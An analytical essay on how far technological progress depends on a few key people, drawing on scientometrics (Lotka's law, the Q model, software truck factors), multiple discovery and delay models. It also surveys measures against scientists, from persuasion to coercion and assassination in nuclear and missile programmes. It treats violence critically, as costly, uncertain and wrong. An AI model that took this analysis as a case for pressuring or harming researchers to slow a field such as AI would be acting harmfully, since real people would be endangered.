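# Key-person dependence in technological progress and its use in strategies to slow it

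## What key-person dependence means and why it matters for slowing a technology

Key-person dependence is the degree to which progress in a field would slow if a few particular people stopped working in it. Businesses know the idea from key-person insurance, which pays a firm when it loses someone it cannot easily replace. In science and engineering, dependence varies widely, from cases where one death ends a line of work to cases where colleagues fill the gap within weeks.

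Whether a technology depends on a few key people matters to anyone who wants to slow it, because a handful of people may seem easier to influence than an industry or a state. Governments have acted on this idea mostly against nuclear and missile programmes, and it has since come up in discussions of artificial intelligence.

### A result, a project, a field

A result, a project or a field can depend on a key person. A result is a single theorem, compound or device, and it depends on a person if nobody else would have reached it at about the same time. A project is an organised effort with a staff, a budget and a goal. A field consists of all the projects and independent researchers working on a class of problems, usually in several countries.

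The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, shows how much the levels can differ. In *Assassination as Non-Proliferation*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) argues that if the project had lost Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence in 1943 or 1944, it would probably not have had a weapon ready by August 1945. They held much unwritten knowledge about the programme and kept up the morale of thousands. He thinks others could have replaced them in 1941, and that by July 1945 the work was mostly complete. William Tobey (2020) is more sceptical in *Overview*, a survey of attacks on nuclear scientists that first appeared in 2012. He thinks that if General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had died during it, the US Army would very likely have found a similar manager.

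No experiment can settle this, and the two writers have different people in mind. But if Wellerstein is even roughly right about the dates, a person's importance to a project changes with the stage of the work.

Even if he was right about the project, we could infer little from that about the field. Physicists in several countries knew about nuclear fission by 1939, and they would still have had that knowledge if the American bomb had been delayed. A state that fears one hostile programme needs only that project to depend on a key person, whereas someone who wants to slow a technology everywhere needs the whole field to depend on one, which is a much stronger condition. Conversely, a field may depend heavily on someone who trains its students and raises its money, even though others would soon have reached all of that person's own results.

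### What a person did and what a person added

A scientist's counterfactual contribution is the part of their contribution that others would not have made, or would have made only later. For a single result, we can express it as a length of time. If a field reaches the result at date *t* with the scientist and at *t′* without them, the counterfactual contribution is *t′ − t*.

The theory of natural selection is the standard example of two people reaching the same idea independently. Darwin wrote a private sketch of it in 1842. On 18 June 1858, he wrote to Charles Lyell that the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace had sent him a manuscript with the same theory. Darwin said that Wallace "could not have made a better short abstract" of the sketch, and that all his own originality would be "smashed".

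Darwin's contribution was enormous, but his counterfactual contribution was small or large depending on which result we ask about. If he had died in 1857, Wallace would presumably still have written his paper, and the theory would have reached print at about the same date, so *t′ − t* is close to zero for the bare idea. It is much larger for the book, because Darwin had been collecting evidence for some twenty years and Wallace had no comparable stock of it. Darwin noticed this difference himself in the same letter, writing that the book would keep its value since "all the labour consists in the application of the theory".

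A key person's work can even delay progress. In *Darwin Deleted*, the historian Peter Bowler (2013) imagined a past in which *On the Origin of Species* never appeared. According to *New Scientist*, he concluded that biology would have ended up in much the same place, and that the shock of the *Origin* may have delayed the acceptance of evolution.

Replacement time is the time a team or field needs to restore a lost person's work. It differs from the delay to the field, and a long replacement time is evidence of a long delay only where all other work depended on what that person was doing. Suppose a laboratory loses its only specialist in some measurement and needs two years to train another. If the project doesn't need the measurement until the third year, the loss causes no delay. If every other group in the laboratory is waiting for the measurement, the delay may be the full two years,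 or longer if people become discouraged and leave.

### Great individuals and social conditions

People argued about how much individuals matter long before anyone thought of slowing science through them. The Scottish essayist Thomas Carlyle said in lectures in 1840 that universal history is "at bottom the history of the great men who have worked here".

The English philosopher Herbert Spencer answered him in *The Study of Sociology* (1873), arguing that the great man, unless heaven sends him, is a product of the society that came before him, with its language, knowledge and tools. James Watt could not have produced a steam engine in a tribe without iron, Spencer wrote, or in England before there were lathes. Laplace would not have got far with the motions of the planets without the mathematics that had accumulated from the Egyptians onwards. Spencer compared crediting the great man with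 the change he sets off to crediting a grain of detonating powder with sinking a ship, while ignoring the charge, the shell and the cannon.

Spencer's examples show that a gifted person can do nothing without the right surroundings, which is less than he wanted to prove. They don't show whether iron, lathes and coal would have led to the steam engine without Watt, which we would need to know to judge whether it depended on him.

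The American philosopher William James addressed this gap in *Great Men and their Environment* (1880). He argued that when a boy kills a sparrow with a stone, it is foolish to overlook the boy and blame the Milky Way, though no doubt the whole universe had some part in it. He thought students of society should take geniuses as given, much as Darwin did the random variations among animals. Society does not produce geniuses in any way we can trace, but it accepts some and rejects others, and those it accepts then change it. A community could develop in many directions, and the accident of who is present decides which one it takes. James conceded that "not every 'man' fits every 'hour'", and he reused Spencer's example of Watt to make the point.

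Most of James's examples, such as Bismarck, Clive of India, Rembrandt and Wagner, come from politics and the arts, where no outside fact determines the answer. Chemists and engineers all work with the same laws of nature, so one would expect them to reach the same results more often than statesmen do. The American sociologist William Ogburn made this argument in the 1920s, relying on cases of multiple discovery, in which two or more people independently reach the same result. Newton and Leibniz both devised calculus, and Ogburn suspected that somebody else would have done so if neither had lived.

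Ogburn thought ability mattered. He wrote that inventors come from the upper end of the range of talent, but that this range may stay much the same from one generation to the next, so every generation has such people. But the stock of knowledge and tools they work with grows. He admitted that nobody could describe that stock fully enough to explain why the aeroplane came when it did and not ten years earlier.

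Particular people may still affect when an invention arrives, even if it would eventually arrive without them. This is roughly the intermediate view, and the Russian Marxist Georgi Plekhanov gave a classic statement of it in 1898. He imagined that a falling brick had killed Robespierre in January 1793. Someone else, perhaps less able, would have taken his place, and his party would have lost power a few months earlier or later than it did. Plekhanov concluded that individuals can change particular features of events but not their general trend.

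Plekhanov also warned that we overestimate the importance of individuals who fill a powerful position. Once Napoleon had become the military ruler France was looking for, no other general could take that role, so we never see what Moreau or Bernadotte would have done in it. We then credit Napoleon personally with the power of the position. Plekhanov called this an optical illusion. It also applies to the head of a famous laboratory, because we don't see the people who would otherwise have done the work.

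There are two reasons to be cautious about applying Plekhanov's argument to technology. First, the illusion explains why we overlook substitutes, but it does not prove that good ones existed. Second, Plekhanov made a partial exception for technical talent. He thought the state of a society's productive forces settled its general direction, but that a gift for discovery and invention, alone among personal qualities, might act on those forces directly.

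The evidence on science has recently moved towards Ogburn's side. *The problem of scientific greatness and the role of ordinary scientists* (2020) describes an intermediate view, in which a discovery that someone else makes independently a year later looks inevitable in the long run, and only its timing was a matter of luck. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tested the claim on large-scale data and found that more than one person or team typically makes a breakthrough independently.

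If that is right, removing a person from a field can at best delay its progress. Tobey likewise thinks an attacker could at most delay a nuclear weapons programme. He adds that a government that has given up on diplomacy may see even a delay as a victory.

### Measures aimed at individuals

The ways of getting a scientist to stop working on something range from conversation to murder.

**Persuasion** leaves the choice with the scientist. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues in the United States and France not to publish their results on nuclear chain reactions, because German physicists would read them.

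**Paid redirection** means offering key people paid work on something else. In the early 1990s the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up a centre in Moscow that paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research.

**Legal restriction** includes travel bans, sanctions and secrecy rules. Governments have used it on their own people as well as on foreigners. Wellerstein recounts that in 1951 the US Atomic Energy Commission began to review trips to Europe by anyone with access to its most sensitive data, because it feared that the Soviet Union might kidnap or kill them. It even considered having the State Department stop them from travelling, to guard against the government's own dependence on key people. Sanctions are aimed at foreigners. In 2011 Fereydoon Abbasi, then head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization and himself the survivor of an attack, complained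 that documents connected with United Nations and European Union sanctions had carried the names and addresses of Iranian scientists whom attackers later killed. He also accused international inspectors of helping to prepare the killings. Tobey calls that accusation "evidence-free", but the complaint about the lists shows how a mild measure can become linked to a violent one.

**Coercion** means threats, detention or abduction. In 1942, the physicists Victor Weisskopf and Hans Bethe proposed that the Allies seize their German colleague Werner Heisenberg. Twenty years later, during Operation Damocles, an Israeli campaign against Egypt's missile programme, scientists were reportedly warned to stop their work.

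The same campaign included killings. Tobey cites the historians Ian Black and Benny Morris, who attribute the 1962 death of Heinz Krug to Israel's Mossad. Krug's company bought supplies for the Egyptian missiles. Between 2007 and 2011, news media reported the violent deaths of four scientists and engineers with links to Iran's nuclear programme. Iran blamed Israel, the United States and Britain at various times, and all three denied responsibility.

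Scientist targeting is the name for the violent end of this range: capturing, threatening, injuring or killing scientists to hinder a weapons programme.

### The argument in seven premises

Whichever measure its advocates favour, the case for slowing a field through individuals comes down to seven premises.

1. **The field depends on few people.** It is not enough that a project does, or that some past result did.
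2. **Someone can identify those people in advance.** A list of past achievements will not do, because, as Tobey points out, the skills that matter are those that future problems will call for. Several Manhattan Project scientists had studied with or under Heisenberg, and they still tended to overestimate his part in the German programme.
3. **Losing them slows the work instead of redirecting it.** Colleagues may switch to another method, or a rival group may take the lead.
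4. **The delay lasts.** Replacement must take long enough to matter, and the field must not make up the lost time afterwards with more money and staff.
5. **Somebody puts the delay to use.** A year gained on a weapons programme has value if diplomats reach an agreement in that year. If they do nothing with it, the same danger arrives twelve months later.
6. **The gains exceed the costs.** For attacks on nuclear scientists, Tobey counts among the costs retaliation, tighter secrecy, less cooperation with inspectors and poorer prospects for a negotiated settlement.
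7. **The act is permissible.** An act can do more good than harm and still be wrong, or illegal. Tobey expects that a state in fear of annihilation would set such scruples aside, and he is careful to call this an assessment of what is likely, not of what is right.

All seven premises must hold. The probability that they do can't exceed that of the least likely premise, and it will usually be well below that. Someone who gave each premise an 80 percent chance, and treated them as independent, would give the whole argument a probability of 0.8⁷, or about 21 percent. At 90 percent each, the figure is 48 percent. The premises are not independent, since a field that depends on very few people may also be one where outsiders can tell who they are, so these numbers only illustrate how quickly confidence falls when an argument needs this many premises.

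How much it matters whether each premise is true depends on the measure chosen. Honest persuasion takes few resources and wrongs nobody, so its advocates mainly need to consider whether it would work. Killing rests on factual premises that are just as uncertain, but it does far more harm, faces much stronger moral and legal objections, and can't be undone if a premise turns out to be false.

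## How unevenly research output is spread

A small share of scientists writes a large share of the papers, a pattern researchers have been measuring for about a century. It is the most obvious reason to suspect that a field depends on a few people.

### Lotka's law and Price's law

The American mathematician Alfred Lotka published the first count of papers per scientist in 1926. According to *Lotka's Inverse Square Law of Scientific Productivity* (2016), he tallied the papers under each name in the 1907–1916 index of *Chemical Abstracts*, and did the same for a list of outstanding contributions to physics. For joint papers, he credited only the senior author. Under Lotka's law, the number of authors with *k* papers is proportional to 1/*k*².

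If *c* is the share of authors with exactly one paper, then *c*/4 have two and *c*/9 have three. The shares must add up to one, so *c*(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = 1. The sum in brackets is π²/6, or about 1.645, which makes *c* about 0.61. So 61 percent of authors have one paper, 15 percent have two, 7 percent have three, and about 6 percent have ten or more.

Real fields match Lotka's law only loosely. *Lotka's Law and Pattern of Author Productivity* (2021) reports that 16,658 of 23,767 authors in the brain concussion literature (70 percent) had a single paper. For South African work on coronary artery disease, *Lotka's Law and Authorship Distribution in Coronary Artery Disease Research* (2021) gives a best-fitting exponent of 2.54 instead of 2, and even that curve fitted poorly.

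In 1963, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price claimed that half of all papers in a field come from the square root of its number of authors, so 100 authors out of 10,000 would write half the literature. *A Review of Theory and Practice in Scientometrics* (2015) notes that Price's law follows from Lotka's, but this is true only if there is no limit on how much one person can write. Under Lotka's law, the most prolific of 10,000 authors would have around 6,000 papers. If we cap careers at 200 papers, half of all papers come from authors with eleven or more, who make up 5.5 percent of authors in a field of any size, or 550 out of 10,000.

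Data from Poland also count against Price's law. *Top performers and top journals* (Kwiek and Roszka, 2026) covers 144,314 scientists, and under the law 380 of them would write half the papers. Applying the law separately to each of the 15 disciplines raises that number to at most about 1,470, or one percent. An earlier study by the same two researchers found that the top one percent of Polish scientists produced about a tenth of the output and the top ten percent produced half. Price's own figure, according to *High research productivity in vertically undifferentiated higher education systems*, was that about 6 percent of scientists write half of all papers, which matches his square-root law only in a field of about 280 authors.

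Output is still very uneven, but a tenth of the scientists in a large field may be thousands of people, far more than anyone could plausibly persuade or coerce one by one.

### Why a long record does not show dependence

A publication record can greatly overstate a scientist's counterfactual contribution, partly because credit gathers on people who are already famous.

In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), the sociologist Robert Merton used Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates to describe how scientists who are already eminent receive more of the credit. He named the pattern after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have receive more. He saw it mainly where scientists of unequal rank wrote a paper together or reached the same result independently. One laureate described a man who had an idea for an experiment but found nobody willing to run it. Three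 others later did the experiment and won the Nobel Prize, and he became "a footnote". The prize record makes those three look essential to an idea that someone else had already had.

Merton pointed out that recognition also brings better facilities, which lead to more results and more recognition. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt measured this in 2018 by comparing applicants who had narrowly won a grant with applicants who had narrowly missed one. The winners later received more than twice as much funding. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* attributes the gap to winners having more resources to apply again and to many losers no longer applying.

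Suppose a leading scientist writes ten good papers with a large grant, and the runner-up would have written eight with the same money. The leader's counterfactual contribution is then closer to two papers than ten. Some of the gap in funding between leaders and their rivals surely reflects real differences in ability. Losing a leader suddenly would still slow the field, because a funder needs time to move the money and the runner-up needs time to build a laboratory.

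Most results now come from teams, which makes individual records even harder to interpret. In 2007, Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi analysed nearly 20 million papers and 2 million patents and showed that teams had increasingly displaced solo authors in almost every field, including among the most cited work. Jones attributes this to what he calls the burden of knowledge. As a field accumulates knowledge, newcomers take longer to reach its frontier, so they specialise more narrowly and have to work with others.

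Team research has mixed implications for dependence on individuals. When ten people share a result, it is less likely to depend entirely on the best-known contributor. But a team of narrow specialists may have only one person who can do a particular job, and that person may be almost unknown outside the team. *Large Teams Overshadow Individual Recognition* (2025) found that the gap between contribution and credit widens with team size, mostly at the expense of junior researchers who work with established colleagues. An outsider who goes by reputation could therefore misjudge which member the team depends on.

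### Predicting who will matter next

Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, tested how well a scientist's past work predicts their later work. They started with 236,884 physicists who published in the *Physical Review* journals between 1893 and 2010, and kept the 2,887 who had careers of at least 20 years, at least ten papers, and at least one paper every five years. They measured a paper's impact by the number of citations it had ten years after publication.

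Sinatra and colleagues found that a physicist's most cited paper was equally likely to fall anywhere in the sequence of their papers, a pattern they call the random-impact rule. For the Nobel laureate Kenneth Wilson, it was the 17th of 48. John Fenn did his Nobel-winning work late in life, after Yale had forced him to retire. Most top papers appeared in the first 20 years of a career, but this timing depended only on how many papers people wrote in each period. It stayed the same when the researchers shuffled the citation counts among each person's papers. They also found the pattern in six other disciplines, from biology to economics.

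To separate luck from lasting differences between people, they proposed the Q model:

*c* = *Q* × *p*

In this model, a paper's citations after ten years, *c*, are the product of *Q* and *p*. *Q* belongs to the scientist and stays roughly constant over a career, while *p*, the potential of the project, is drawn at random from a distribution that is the same for everyone. Sinatra and colleagues estimated a variance of 0.21 for log *Q* and 0.93 for log *p*, with no correlation between them. Since log *c* is the sum of the two, on those figures lasting differences between scientists explain about 18 percent of the variation in log citations (0.21 out of 1.14), and the luck of the project explains the rest.

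Even that 18 percent makes a large difference over many papers. In the model, a scientist with 100 papers and a *Q* of 1.2 can expect their most cited paper to get about 30 citations, while one with a *Q* of 10 can expect about 250. Twenty papers are enough to estimate *Q* to within about 10 percent.

An outsider could draw up a reasonable list of people whose papers will go on attracting citations. The list would not show when each person's most important paper would come, or whether they had already written it. Under the random-impact rule, someone who has published 20 of an eventual 50 papers has a 40 percent chance of having already published their most cited one. The list would also rank people by citations, which are weak evidence of whether others would have done the same work.

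It is also unclear what *Q* measures. The main sample leaves out everyone who quit science early, and Sinatra and colleagues acknowledge that *Q* could reflect a scientist's education or institution and the mathematics would be the same. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) argues that a model in which scientists copy references from one another at random could also produce authors with many highly cited papers.

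The timing is not purely random either. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) showed that a person's best works tend to come close together, which a constant *Q* cannot explain, and *Mid-career pitfall of consecutive success in science* (2024) confirmed the clustering. Streaks begin at random points in a career, but an observer who noticed one under way would have some idea of what was coming. *Quantifying the dynamics of peak disruption in scientific careers* reports that researchers in physics and computer science publish their most disruptive paper earlier than chance would predict. If so, that paper is more likely to have been published already by the time a researcher's record is long enough to attract attention.

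Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, applied the same ideas to programmers who publish software packages on the code-hosting site GitHub. They measured success by how many other packages came to rely on a person's work. In their main test, on about 12,000 careers, the biggest success came on average 54.8 percent of the way through, compared with the 56.2 percent expected by pure chance. A lasting personal factor explained about a fifth of the tendency for one success to follow another, and fading momentum explained the rest. That split is uncertain, because the personal share ranged from 18 to 100 percent depending on which half of the data they used and how they treated a gap in it. They also think the personal factor includes visibility and position on the platform as well as skill.

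### The truck factor

Software developers measure dependence more directly with the truck factor, or bus factor, which is the smallest number of people whose departure would stall a project. Researchers can estimate this number for thousands of projects because public code repositories record who changed each file and when.

Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, began by scoring each developer's authorship of each file:

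3.293 + 1.098 *F* + 0.164 *D* − 0.321 ln(1 + *A*)

*F* is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise, *D* is the number of changes the developer has made to it, and *A* is the number of changes by everyone else. A developer counts as an author of a file if their score is close enough to the highest score for that file. The algorithm then removes the developer who is an author of the most files, checks how many files still have an author, and repeats until fewer than half of the files do. The number of developers removed is the truck factor.

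Of 133 popular GitHub projects, 34 percent had a truck factor of one and 31 percent had a factor of two, while Linux had a factor of 57. The estimates depend heavily on which files are included. Homebrew, a tool for installing software, had a factor of 250 with its thousands of volunteer-written installation recipes and 2 without them.

The researchers asked developers whether losing these people would put their project in trouble. Developers from 24 projects agreed, those from 6 partly agreed and those from 27 disagreed. Most who disagreed thought others could take over.

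A later study, *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019), examined 1,932 popular projects to see what happens when key developers leave. Of these projects, 57 percent had a truck factor of one and 25 percent a factor of two. Developers counted as gone if their last change came at least a year before the project's latest one. By that test, 315 projects had lost all their key developers, and 128 of them, or 41 percent, survived by attracting at least one new key developer. Of the survivors, 86 percent needed only one, and in 64 percent that person took over within a year. Among the 33 new key developers who answered a survey, the most common motive was that they used the software themselves.

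Smaller projects did worse than those in the 2019 study. *Myth* (Nourry, Kondo and colleagues, 2024) repeated the study on 36,464 projects with at least 20 stars (GitHub's mark of approval) and ten contributors. Nearly 90 percent had lost all their key developers at some point, and only 27 percent of those recovered. The projects that recovered were younger than the others in the 2019 study but older in the 2024 one.

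The widest survey, *A Global Author-Identity Map for the World of Code* (2026), covers 189.9 million projects and defines the bus factor as the number of developers who together made half of a project's changes. The bus factor is one for 96.5 percent of projects, but most repositories are small and many are personal, so this figure is weak evidence about software that people rely on. *Tracking Down Software Cluster Bombs* (2025) used another definition and found bus factors above 100 for some widely used components, such as the Qt toolkit. All these measures also rely on the assumption that whoever submitted the code understands it. AI coding tools weaken that assumption, and *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (2025) adapted Avelino's algorithm to study the effect.

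### From software projects to research fields

Researchers can watch a software project lose its key people and see whether anyone replaces them. The 2019 results suggest that records of authorship overstate dependence, because two in five of the popular projects that lost everyone the algorithm had marked as essential later recovered. They also show that the dependence is often real, since most of these projects did not recover even though anyone could have taken over their public code.

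These rates don't carry over to research. Developers choose when to leave, and many probably leave because a project is finished or failing, so we can't blame all of the later decline on their departure. Studies of scientists who died suddenly largely avoid this problem. People who take over a software project also inherit all its code, but those who take over a laboratory may lack skills that nobody wrote down, which would make research projects more fragile than software. Money has the opposite effect, because a weapons programme or a company can recruit replacements, while many open-source projects rely on volunteers. A developer on one funded project told Avelino's team that if its four main authors left, "the project would hire some more people".

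An open-source project with a truck factor of one could stall if it lost a single developer, but its field may not, because users can switch to a rival project or write a replacement. A truck factor of one is therefore a poor guide to how long the field would be delayed.

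## Multiple discovery and the length of a delay

A research field can absorb the loss of a scientist if somebody else is already close to the same result. The history of multiple discovery shows how often this has been the case. It also gives some idea of how long the loss would delay the field, because the time between the first discovery and the second roughly measures the first discoverer's counterfactual contribution.

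### The case for multiples

William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published the best-known list of multiples in 1922. According to Kelly's *What Technology Wants* (2010), they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for parallel discoveries made between 1420 and 1901, and found 148. Five men claimed to have invented the steamboat, and at least six claimed to have run the first electric railway. Ogburn and Thomas thought that once railways and electric motors existed, somebody was bound to combine them. Writing for Your Life's *A collection of existing parts* notes that in most of the 148 cases, the parallel discoveries came within a decade of each other, so a delay of several years is still possible.

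According to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, Robert Merton argued in 1961 that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", and that singletons, which only one person ever makes, are the ones that need a special explanation. He pointed to Henry Cavendish, who died leaving many unpublished results, which other scientists later rediscovered without having seen his work. Merton also thought that scientists' anxiety about priority showed that they expected others to make the same discoveries first. The historian John Hedley Brooke counts this among Merton's more plausible arguments.

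In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), Merton wrote that a discovery is inevitable only if enough capable people are working on the problem. Nobody knows how many are enough, because we usually hear only of those who succeeded. He was arguing against funders who wanted to cut "wasteful duplication". If they paid for only one group per problem, he warned, the discovery might not be made for some time. On this view, a field depends on a few people partly because of how it spends its money.

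Lemley's law article *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2011; final version 2012) makes a similar case about technology. He concludes that almost every significant technology was invented by two or more independent teams at about the same time. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day, and Robert Fulton was one of eight people who developed steamboats. Lemley also cites evidence that 90 to 98 percent of modern patent lawsuits are against independent inventors, not copiers.

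He gives several reasons for the pattern. A new demand, or a material that suddenly becomes cheap, gives many inventors the same opportunity. They start from the same earlier work, and only certain designs are physically possible. When an invention does have a single source, he thinks the cause is often a laboratory accident. Written Description (2011), a patent law blog, lists penicillin and the photocopier among his exceptions.

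Some of this history is disputed. Howells and Katznelson say in *A Critique of Mark Lemley's "The Myth of the Sole Inventor"* (IPWatchdog, 2011) that Lemley has his facts wrong on Edison, the Wright brothers, Watt and penicillin. In *Lemley Responds* (2011), Lemley stands by his view that inventors build on one another's work and race one another. We can't work out how common multiples are from famous cases, whoever is right about Edison.

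### What chance would produce

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton showed that multiples could turn up in large numbers even if no discovery were inevitable. Suppose many people each have a small chance of making a particular discovery, and that on average *m* of them make it. The probability that exactly *k* people do so is then roughly

*e*^(−*m*) *m*^*k* / *k*!

which is the Poisson distribution. If *m* is 1, nobody makes the discovery in 37 percent of cases, one person does in 37 percent, two do in 18 percent, and three or more do in 8 percent. Doubles are common in this model and larger groups are rare, as in the historical lists. Yet more than a third of the possible discoveries never happen, and 58 percent of those that do happen have a single discoverer.

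Simonton also ran six computer simulations with added complications, such as whether scientists hear of one another's successes and failures. All six produced the same distribution of doubles, triples and larger groups, but they differed in how many discoveries nobody made. So even a complete list of multiples would not be enough to work out how much a field misses when it has fewer people.

### How often scientists do the same work

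Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that a list made by looking for multiple discoveries shows only that independent discovery is possible. To find out how often it happens, we have to start with all discoveries, including those that only one person made.

Structural biology comes closest to allowing this. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and journals require them to deposit each structure in a shared database, where it stays hidden until publication. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) used these records to find teams that had finished the same or a very similar protein before either could see the other's structure. They found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5 percent of 67,297 projects.

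In one race, a team at Leiden University collected its data seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine, but the Irvine team deposited its structure a week before Leiden, on 27 March 2013. The database released the Irvine structure in June and the Leiden one in August, and the Leiden team wrote that the two agreed on how the proteins fitted together. Without the Irvine team, the field would have had the structure about two months later.

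Scientists overestimate both the risk of being scooped and the citations they lose when it happens. The 822 structural biologists who answered Hill and Stein's survey put the chance of being scooped between submission and publication at 27 percent, but the true figure was about 3 percent. They also expected a scooped paper to get 59 percent fewer citations than the winner, but it got 21 percent fewer. Merton was right that scientists fear being beaten, but their fear is poor evidence of how often it happens.

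Other sources also give low rates. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics by the sociologist Warren Hagstrom, 63 percent said that somebody had anticipated their work at least once, but only 1.2 percent said it had happened on their current project. Clancy assumes that respondents were halfway through their projects on average, so he doubles that figure to get about 2.5 percent per project. He also finds that at most 0.02 percent of successful American patent applications led to a formal dispute over who had invented first.

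Clancy then asks how long we would wait for a rediscovery. If the chance is 2 to 3 percent a year and stays constant, the probability that nobody else publishes the result within 20 years is 54 to 67 percent. These probabilities may be too high for structural biology, because Hill and Stein's 3 percent covers only the time between deposit and release, which is usually two to six months. If that period is four months, the rate is about 9 percent a year, and the chance of a 20-year wait falls to about 15 percent. But this rate is an average over popular and unpopular proteins, and many of the unpopular ones may have no second team working on them.

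Parallel efforts are far more common for famous inventions than for ordinary papers. *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (Potter 2025) examines about 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970, taken from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions, which does not select for multiple inventions. Potter found some kind of parallel effort for 105 (55 percent). For 72 (38 percent), more than one effort succeeded or came close. The shares varied little between types of invention, and the overall rate changed little over time.

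Potter and Clancy both think the difference arises because important problems attract more people. Hill and Stein's data support this explanation, since papers on contested proteins received 26 citations in five years, against 17 for the others. Their *Race to the Bottom* likewise reports that the projects with the most scientific potential attract the most competitors. If an important result has a 10 percent chance of rediscovery each year, the chance that rediscovery takes more than 20 years is only 12 percent. Anyone who wants to slow a technology presumably thinks it important, and others probably do too, so the higher rates are more relevant.

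Clancy worries most about ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, since few people will have been working on them. Potter's sample includes some of these, such as electrical induction, and still has a high rate of multiples. He calls this weak evidence because he did not separate such ideas from those people were already looking for.

### When two discoveries count as the same

Counting multiples also requires a rule for when two discoveries are the same. Michaël Bikard, who studies innovation, writes in INSEAD Knowledge that critics "pilloried" Ogburn and Thomas for being vague about this. He relies on other scientists' judgment instead, using an algorithm he wrote to find "idea twins", pairs of papers that later authors repeatedly cite together in the same parenthesis. The algorithm found 10,927 pairs in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. The papers in a pair tend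 to have similar wording, and journals often printed them back to back.

Idea twins address the complaint about vagueness, but they can't show how common multiples are. The algorithm requires both papers in a pair to have at least five citations, and at least three papers that cite them together to be available in full, so it misses twins that were rarely cited. Hill and Stein avoid this problem by matching the proteins themselves, and their data include projects that were never published.

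Inventions are harder to match. Potter counts a parallel effort if somebody described a mechanism that could plausibly have worked, even if nobody built it. Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent for something like a transistor in 1926, long before Bell Labs made one, but he almost certainly couldn't have built a working version with the materials of the time. His patent shows that someone else would have had the idea, but not that a working transistor would have arrived at the same time without Bell Labs, so Potter's 38 percent is a better guide to delays than his 55 percent. Independence is also difficult to establish. Thomas Hancock developed a way to vulcanise rubber in England, but apparently only after studying a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber.

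A strict definition can mislead too, because a technology can often go ahead with a different design. Carl Gustaf de Laval and Charles Parsons produced different types of steam turbine within two years of each other. According to Lemley, James Watt's patents drove his rivals to try other kinds of steam engine, and one of those made steam power practical. A count of identical inventions would leave out these substitutes, which matter a great deal to anyone trying to stop the technology.

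### Results that stood alone

Potter found no parallel effort for 85 of his inventions. Merton would reply that many of these would have been multiples if rivals hadn't given up once they saw the result in print. This is surely true of some of them, but it makes Merton's claim difficult to test, since we can't observe discoveries that people would have made if they hadn't read about them.

The best test of whether discoveries are inevitable looks at scientists who were cut off from each other. Clancy describes research by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger on the First World War, when the share of citations going to papers from the enemy side fell by 85 percent. The titles of the two sides' papers became less alike with each year of the war. If discoveries were inevitable, the two sides should have kept finding the same things separately.

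The Cold War separated mathematicians for much longer. Andrei Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Arnold built a school in Moscow, and American mathematicians did much less work in its specialities than one would expect from their numbers. A problem had stumped the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis for 20 years, and he had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. When the Soviet Union opened up, he sought help there and found that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

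A large and capable community can miss particular results for decades, which counts against the strong form of Merton's claim, but the community as a whole need not fall behind. Clancy notes that the arrival of Soviet ideas had no clear large effect on the quality of mathematics, and suggests that either the most important ideas had already crossed the border or both sides had found them independently. American mathematicians had also been working on other problems.

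### A simple model of delay

We can estimate the delay with a simple model. Suppose *n* independent efforts are pursuing the same result, for instance laboratories testing similar drugs or rival companies training similar AI systems. Each succeeds at a constant rate *r* per year, so that its chance of success in any short period is *r* times the length of that period. Together they succeed at rate *nr*, and the expected wait for the first success is 1/(*nr*). If one of them stops, the expected wait becomes 1/((*n* − 1)*r*), and the added delay is

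1/((*n* − 1)*r*) − 1/(*nr*) = 1/(*n*(*n* − 1)*r*)

Another way to reach this formula is to note that the lost effort had a 1/*n* chance of finishing first. If it would have, the field must wait a further 1/((*n* − 1)*r*) on average for somebody else. If it would not have, the loss makes no difference to the date. With *r* = 0.1, the model gives these figures:

| Number of efforts | Expected wait | Expected wait without one of them | Added delay | Added delay if the lost effort would have been first |
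|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 years | 10 years | 5 years | 10 years |
| 5 | 2 years | 2.5 years | 6 months | 2.5 years |
| 20 | 6 months | 6.3 months | about 10 days | 6.3 months |

The last column shows the winner's counterfactual contribution, which a historian can try to estimate afterwards. Anyone who wants to slow a field must act before the winner is known, and should expect only the much smaller delay in the second-to-last column. This is one reason individuals can look like better targets in hindsight than they are. Even stopping ten of 20 efforts would only double the expected wait, from six months to a year.

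Much research consists of many small improvements rather than a single discovery. If a person who supplies a share *s* of a field's pace leaves, the field moves at 1 − *s* of its normal speed until a replacement arrives. After a time *T*, it has fallen behind by *sT*. Losing someone who supplies 5 percent of the pace and replacing them after a year delays the field by 0.05 years, or about 18 days. If the replacement starts at once but improves steadily over the year before reaching full speed, the delay is about nine days. If nobody replaces the person, the delay keeps growing, and a goal that was ten years away takes about six months longer.

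### What the models leave out

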